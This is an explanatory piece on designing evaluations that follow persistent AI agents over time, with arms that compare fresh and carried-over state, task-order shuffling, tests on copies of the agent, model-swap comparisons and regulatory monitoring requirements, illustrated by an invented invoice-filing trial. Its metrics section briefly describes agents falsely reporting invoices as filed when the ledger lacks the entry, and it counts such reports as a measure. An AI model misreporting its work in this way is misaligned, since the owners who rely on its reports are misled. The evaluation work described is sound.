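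A much cheaper test can show whether a model has changed at all, though not whether it has become worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests a single token and compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens with those from earlier requests. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions, and detected small changes to a model at least as well. The test works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and it would miss a change to the harness or the agent's notes. But a tester could use it on both the agent's model and the grader, and do the thousands of full runs only when one of them has changed.

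## How should an evaluation that follows an agent over time be built?

Thousands of runs can show that an agent's results have worsened, but explaining why requires comparing it with an agent that lacks the suspected cause. A tester therefore has to run the same tasks under several conditions, known as arms. For example, a trial of the building firm's agent might have 30 weekly sessions of 10 invoices each. This trial and its results are invented, but its size is realistic; *MetaClaw* (2026) tested agents over 30 simulated workdays, with 10 to 15 questions a day.

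### From a question to a comparison

The firm might want to know whether the agent improves with practice, whether it still knows how to handle a supplier that has not billed for months, whether its notes and history do harm, or whether the provider has changed something. A single persistent run cannot settle any of these, so the trial has four arms:

- **Fresh start:** the harness clears the conversation and the notes before every invoice.
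- **Full persistence:** the agent resumes the same conversation every week and keeps its notes.
- **Notes only:** the agent keeps its notes, but the harness clears the conversation before every invoice.
- **Frozen notes:** this arm is identical to notes only until the end of session 10. After that, the agent can read its notes but not change them.

In every arm, the harness loads a correct ledger before each invoice and tells the agent so, so that old errors in the ledger don't affect new work. The owner's rules are in a file the agent can always open, because a fresh agent can't follow rules it hasn't seen.

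| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does carried-over state help or harm overall? | full persistence − fresh start |
| What does the conversation history contribute? | full persistence − notes only |
| What do the notes contribute? | notes only − fresh start |
| Do notes written after session 10 help or harm? | notes only − frozen notes |
| Has the model or harness changed? | fresh start now − fresh start earlier, on the same tasks |

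The contributions of history and notes add up to the overall effect, but they are not fully separate, because an agent that can see its history may write fewer notes. The tester can check for this by clearing the history from a copy of the full-persistence agent and measuring how well it performs with only its notes.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends matched runs with and without accumulated state, and warns against mistaking the effect of a longer context for learning. One safeguard is to give another copy of the agent equally long notes from an unrelated firm, as Qin and colleagues did when they gave research agents notes from unrelated tasks. If the unrelated notes help as much as the agent's own, the improvement doesn't come from what the agent's notes say. All runs should have the same limits on time and tokens.

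The choice of baseline can change whether a memory system appears to help. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of MetaClaw's tasks, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. But adding a memory system to a harness that already had its own gave worse results than the built-in memory alone in 11 of 50 comparisons. One model recovered rules from earlier sessions by calling a tool, even without a memory system, so a tester should search the logs of the fresh-start arm for signs that the agent has found work from earlier sessions.

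### Anchors, siblings and a change of rule

The anchor tasks in this trial are 20 invoices from the agent's first sessions. The agent may remember the answers, so each anchor has a sibling, an unseen invoice that requires the same steps. For a timber bill with delivery on a separate line, the sibling might be another timber bill with different amounts.

*MedEvoEval* (2026) shows why both kinds are needed. It gave an agent playing a doctor the same 500 simulated cases several times. The agent passed 5.6% of them without memory and 9.6% while building a memory from nothing. Two rounds later, it passed 28.4%, but by then it had seen every case twice. The benchmark also compared the agent with and without its accumulated memory on 200 new cases. With the memory, the agent needed fewer turns and scored higher on a combined utility measure, which is better evidence of general learning than the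 gain on repeated cases. It kept writing to its memory during this test, so some of the benefit may have come from the new cases.

At session 16 of the invoice trial, the owner lowers the limit above which the agent must ask permission, from €2,000 to €1,500, and updates the rules file. An invoice for €1,700 then shows which limit the agent follows. Invoices for €2,300 serve as controls, because the agent should ask about them under either limit. If it stops asking about those too, an outdated limit can't explain why.

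To test retention, the tester has the plumber send no invoices between sessions 11 and 20, compares the agent's scores on the plumber's siblings before and after the gap, and subtracts any change in the fresh-start arm. Similarly, in the poker job built by Asawa and colleagues, the first opponent returns after the agent has played 30 hands against a different one. Facts that the owner mentions only once need separate questions, since a fresh agent could not answer them. If the agent gets one wrong, the tester can give it its stored notes and then the original message to help locate the fault.

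The amount of feedback also affects how much an agent can learn. In MetaClaw, each question comes with the result of the previous one. The building firm's owner corrects only the errors she notices, so a trial that reported every error would probably overstate how much the agent learns at the firm.

### Running the tasks in different orders

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found that the usual order of a benchmark's tasks can make a learning method look more effective than it is. They tested ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from finished episodes, on 812 web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini. The lessons raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3% in the usual order, which happened to begin with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders.

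The loss after shuffling is a stronger finding than the gain of 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. On a second set of web tasks, ReasoningBank was much less sensitive to order. Some of the lessons recommended software commands that were impossible in a browser-only environment, which may explain some of the losses. Giving the lesson-writing step more information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

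Runs that repeat the same tasks in the same order can also diverge, because an early success or failure changes the lessons the agent can use on later tasks. On 48 tasks that involved several websites, the best and worst of three ReasoningBank runs differed by five tasks (10 percentage points). Without memory, the gap was one task. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but Ye and colleagues found more variation with saved lessons than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons.

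Repeating a single task order would miss an important part of the variation in scores. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 points from randomness in the model's output on a set of simulated household chores.

The invoice trial runs the invoices in ten orders, the same ten in each arm. The tester leaves the plumber's gap intact and shuffles invoices only within sessions 1 to 15 and within sessions 16 to 30, so that the rule change stays in place. Asawa and colleagues similarly shuffled tasks within each stage of most jobs. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) also freezes the memory at the end of each shuffled series and tests it on one fixed set of tasks, so harder tasks at the end of a series cannot explain a lower score.

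### Testing a copy of the agent

At the end of sessions 10, 15, 20 and 30, the tester copies the agent's whole state and gives the copies the 20 anchors and 20 siblings. Each test starts from the same saved state, and the tester deletes the copies afterwards. Testing the working agent instead would give it 40 extra tasks of practice at session 10, when it has handled only 100 invoices. Deleting the copies also keeps the siblings unfamiliar to the agent, so the tester can reuse them at every checkpoint.

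Suppose that at session 15 the notes-only copies get 96% of the anchors and 88% of the siblings right, while the fresh-start agent gets 80% of both. The notes then raise accuracy by 16 points on familiar invoices but only 8 on new ones. The firm should rely on the smaller figure, since next week's invoices will be new.

A complete copy includes the conversation, notes, files, mailbox, ledger and harness settings. *Planarian* (2026) describes software for saving and copying an agent's local files and the remote services it uses. Its "rollback" restores this environment but not the conversation, so an agent would still remember a test afterwards. Its "fork" creates a separate branch while the original continues, which suits testing better, provided the tester also copies the conversation. The copy should use a simulated mailbox, or it might email a real supplier about a test invoice.

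Frozen copies of an agent can also be tested on tasks it has not yet reached. Chen and colleagues did this and found that lessons about one kind of task had made their agent worse at another kind it had not yet practised.

### Changing one thing on purpose

To measure the effect of an update, the tester makes two copies of the agent at session 20, changes the model in one, and gives both the same invoices for the remaining ten sessions. The unchanged copy shows what would have happened without the update. Zhu and colleagues used such pairs but replaced only the model that writes the memory. A provider's update would normally affect how the agent reads the memory as well as how it writes it, so in the invoice trial the tester replaces the model for both.

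The tester also needs fresh-start runs with both models, because a new model may be better in general but work badly with the old model's notes. Hypothetical success rates for sessions 21 to 30 might look like this:

| | Fresh start | With notes from the first 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 86% |
| New model | 88% | 87% |

The new model is 8 points better than the old one from a fresh start, but only one point better with the notes, so an owner who saw only the second result might conclude that the models are about equally good. The notes raised the old model's score by 6 points and lowered the new model's by 1, so the firm should consider letting the new model write its own notes.

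The same method works for a forced compaction, a new system prompt or a lost file. It can also test a week of inactivity, but only if the harness's clock moves forward. According to *SCLATE*, MetaClaw simulates time passing by putting dates in the prompt. Dates in a prompt would not have triggered the Claude Code fault that appeared after an hour's inactivity. Two unchanged copies will also come to behave differently by chance, so the tester should run some pairs with no event to measure how much.

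The evaluation also needs a rule for accidental failures. Froger and colleagues repeated an attempt when a server crashed or a model became unavailable, so that the failure wouldn't affect later tasks. That is right for measuring the agent, but a firm that wants to measure the dependability of the whole service should count those failures too.

### What to record

Success rates should come with a record of how the agent worked. For each invoice, the trial logs:

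- effort: tokens and model calls
- checking: whether the agent opened the attachment and the rules file
- questions to the owner: needed and unneeded ones separately
- false reports: whether the agent's closing message claims an entry that the ledger lacks

These records can show why a score fell. For example, an agent that Chen and colleagues tested lost accuracy because it asked for missing details less often.

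An evaluation should also count false reports separately, because two agents with equal success rates can differ in how many of their failures they report to the owner. The trial records the share of all invoices that the agent gets wrong but reports as done.

### Reading the results

Suppose the trial produces the following success rates, in percent, averaged over the ten orders:

| Arm | Sessions 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | All 30 |
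|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Full persistence | 84 | 88 | 70 | 78 | 80.3 |
| Notes only | 83 | 88 | 76 | 86 | 83.7 |
| Frozen notes | 83 | 86 | 72 | 73 | 78.3 |

Experience helped by 7 points before the rule changed and hurt by 9 points immediately afterwards, but full persistence and a fresh start look equivalent on the overall average. The fresh-start arm stayed level throughout, so neither harder invoices nor a change by the provider can explain the swing.

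Before the rule change, the agent did as well with its notes alone as with full persistence, so the conversation history didn't help. In sessions 21 to 30, full persistence was still 8 points behind notes only, which suggests that the agent kept following the old rule because it was in the history. The logs could support this explanation if the full-persistence agent rarely opened the rules file while the notes-only agent opened it every week. Frozen notes did about as well as growing ones until session 15 but ended 13 points behind, so being able to revise notes mattered only after a rule had changed. Based on these results, the firm should keep the notes and clear the conversation history.

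Each five-session figure is based on 500 invoices, so a difference between two arms is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and by more if failures cluster within sessions. The 2-point difference between 88 and 86 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

A report on such a trial should show each run's curve as well as the average. An average of 70% could mean that all ten runs dipped or that three collapsed, and the two problems need different fixes. The report should also give the worst stretch, here the 70% in sessions 16 to 20. The tester should set the length of a stretch in advance and report the worst stretch for the fresh-start arm too, because the lowest of many stretches is always low partly by chance.

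### Can a chain of ordinary tasks test learning?

Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in such a series. Asawa and colleagues require that an agent start each job in their benchmark well below the maximum score, that the job's tasks share a hidden pattern, and that early tasks reveal it. They argue that these requirements rule out chaining tasks from existing benchmarks, because a strong model could do well on such varied tasks without learning anything along the way.

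Froger and colleagues chain existing tasks. They object that a series designed to reward learning cannot show whether carrying state from one task to the next helps or hurts in ordinary work, where each task can be solved without the others.

Both groups subtract a score with resets from a score without them, but a result of zero means something different for each. On a purpose-built series, it means the agent failed to learn something it could have learned. On a chain of ordinary tasks, it is a fairly good result, since the agent has carried a long history without doing worse on average. But it is weak evidence of the agent's ability to learn, because the tasks may have offered nothing to learn that would affect the score. An agent could therefore do well on either test and badly on the other.

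The distinction between the two kinds of series is also less sharp than the argument suggests. One of the six jobs built by Asawa and colleagues consists of 19 issues from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark. They chose issues from two projects, with each project's issues spanning at most a year, so that what an agent learned about the code would remain useful. An agent scores higher for a correct repair if it takes fewer steps, so it can improve even on issues it could solve anyway.

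Agents could also learn from Froger and colleagues' chains, since the agents that kept their history opened fewer files. A pass-or-fail score doesn't reflect that difference, so whether a chain can reveal learning depends on the scoring as well as the tasks.

The building firm needs both kinds of evidence. A random sample of its real invoices would show whether persistence does harm in normal work, but it might contain too few repeated patterns to show whether the agent learns from practice. The firm would need the siblings and the returning plumber to test for that learning.

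### Cost and realism

The full trial takes about 19,000 invoice runs, including the checkpoint tests and the model change. Sharing the first ten sessions between the frozen-notes and notes-only arms saves 1,000 runs. Running Asawa and colleagues' 301 tasks once cost between $7.60 and $62.80, depending on the system. At those rates the trial would cost roughly $480 to $4,000, and more if an invoice takes more work than one of their tasks. That is affordable for a provider but a lot for a small firm. A small firm could run only the fresh-start arm and the set-up it uses, but then it couldn't tell which part of the state causes a problem.

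Even the full trial of 300 invoices is short, covering only five weeks of work for an agent that receives 60 every Friday. Published tests are similarly limited, ranging from 40 tasks in a sequence (Froger and colleagues) to 200 sessions (Zhu and colleagues). Asawa and colleagues point out that longer series cost more and are harder to validate. A good result after 300 invoices does not rule out a decline in the tenth month, so the firm should keep testing copies of its working agent.

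Simulated people are another weakness, because a scripted owner, unlike a real one, answers every question immediately and never contradicts herself. Zhu and colleagues write that their artificial histories still need to be compared with data from deployed agents. The building firm could replay last year's invoices, for which the accountant has already checked the ledger. But the old records would not contain the owner's answers to questions that only the new agent asks, so someone would have to supply those answers.

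### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on monitoring is much less specific. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to monitor how a system functions and behaves in production, and to plan for user feedback, incidents and changes to the system. The 2026 report by Rao and colleagues for the institute deals mainly with obstacles to such monitoring.

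The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The Act does not list filing supplier invoices as a high-risk use. Neither the framework nor Article 72 calls for a comparison with a fresh agent, so data collected under either may not show why an error rate has changed.

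Researchers at Princeton University go further than either document by recommending, besides regular re-evaluation, minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent goes into service. They would set stricter requirements for agents that work alone than for those whose output people review. The invoice agent works alone, so a minimum success rate should apply to its worst stretch as well as its average. If a minimum of 80% applied only to the average, the full-persistence agent would pass with 80.3%, even though it got three invoices in ten wrong for five weeks after the rule changed.
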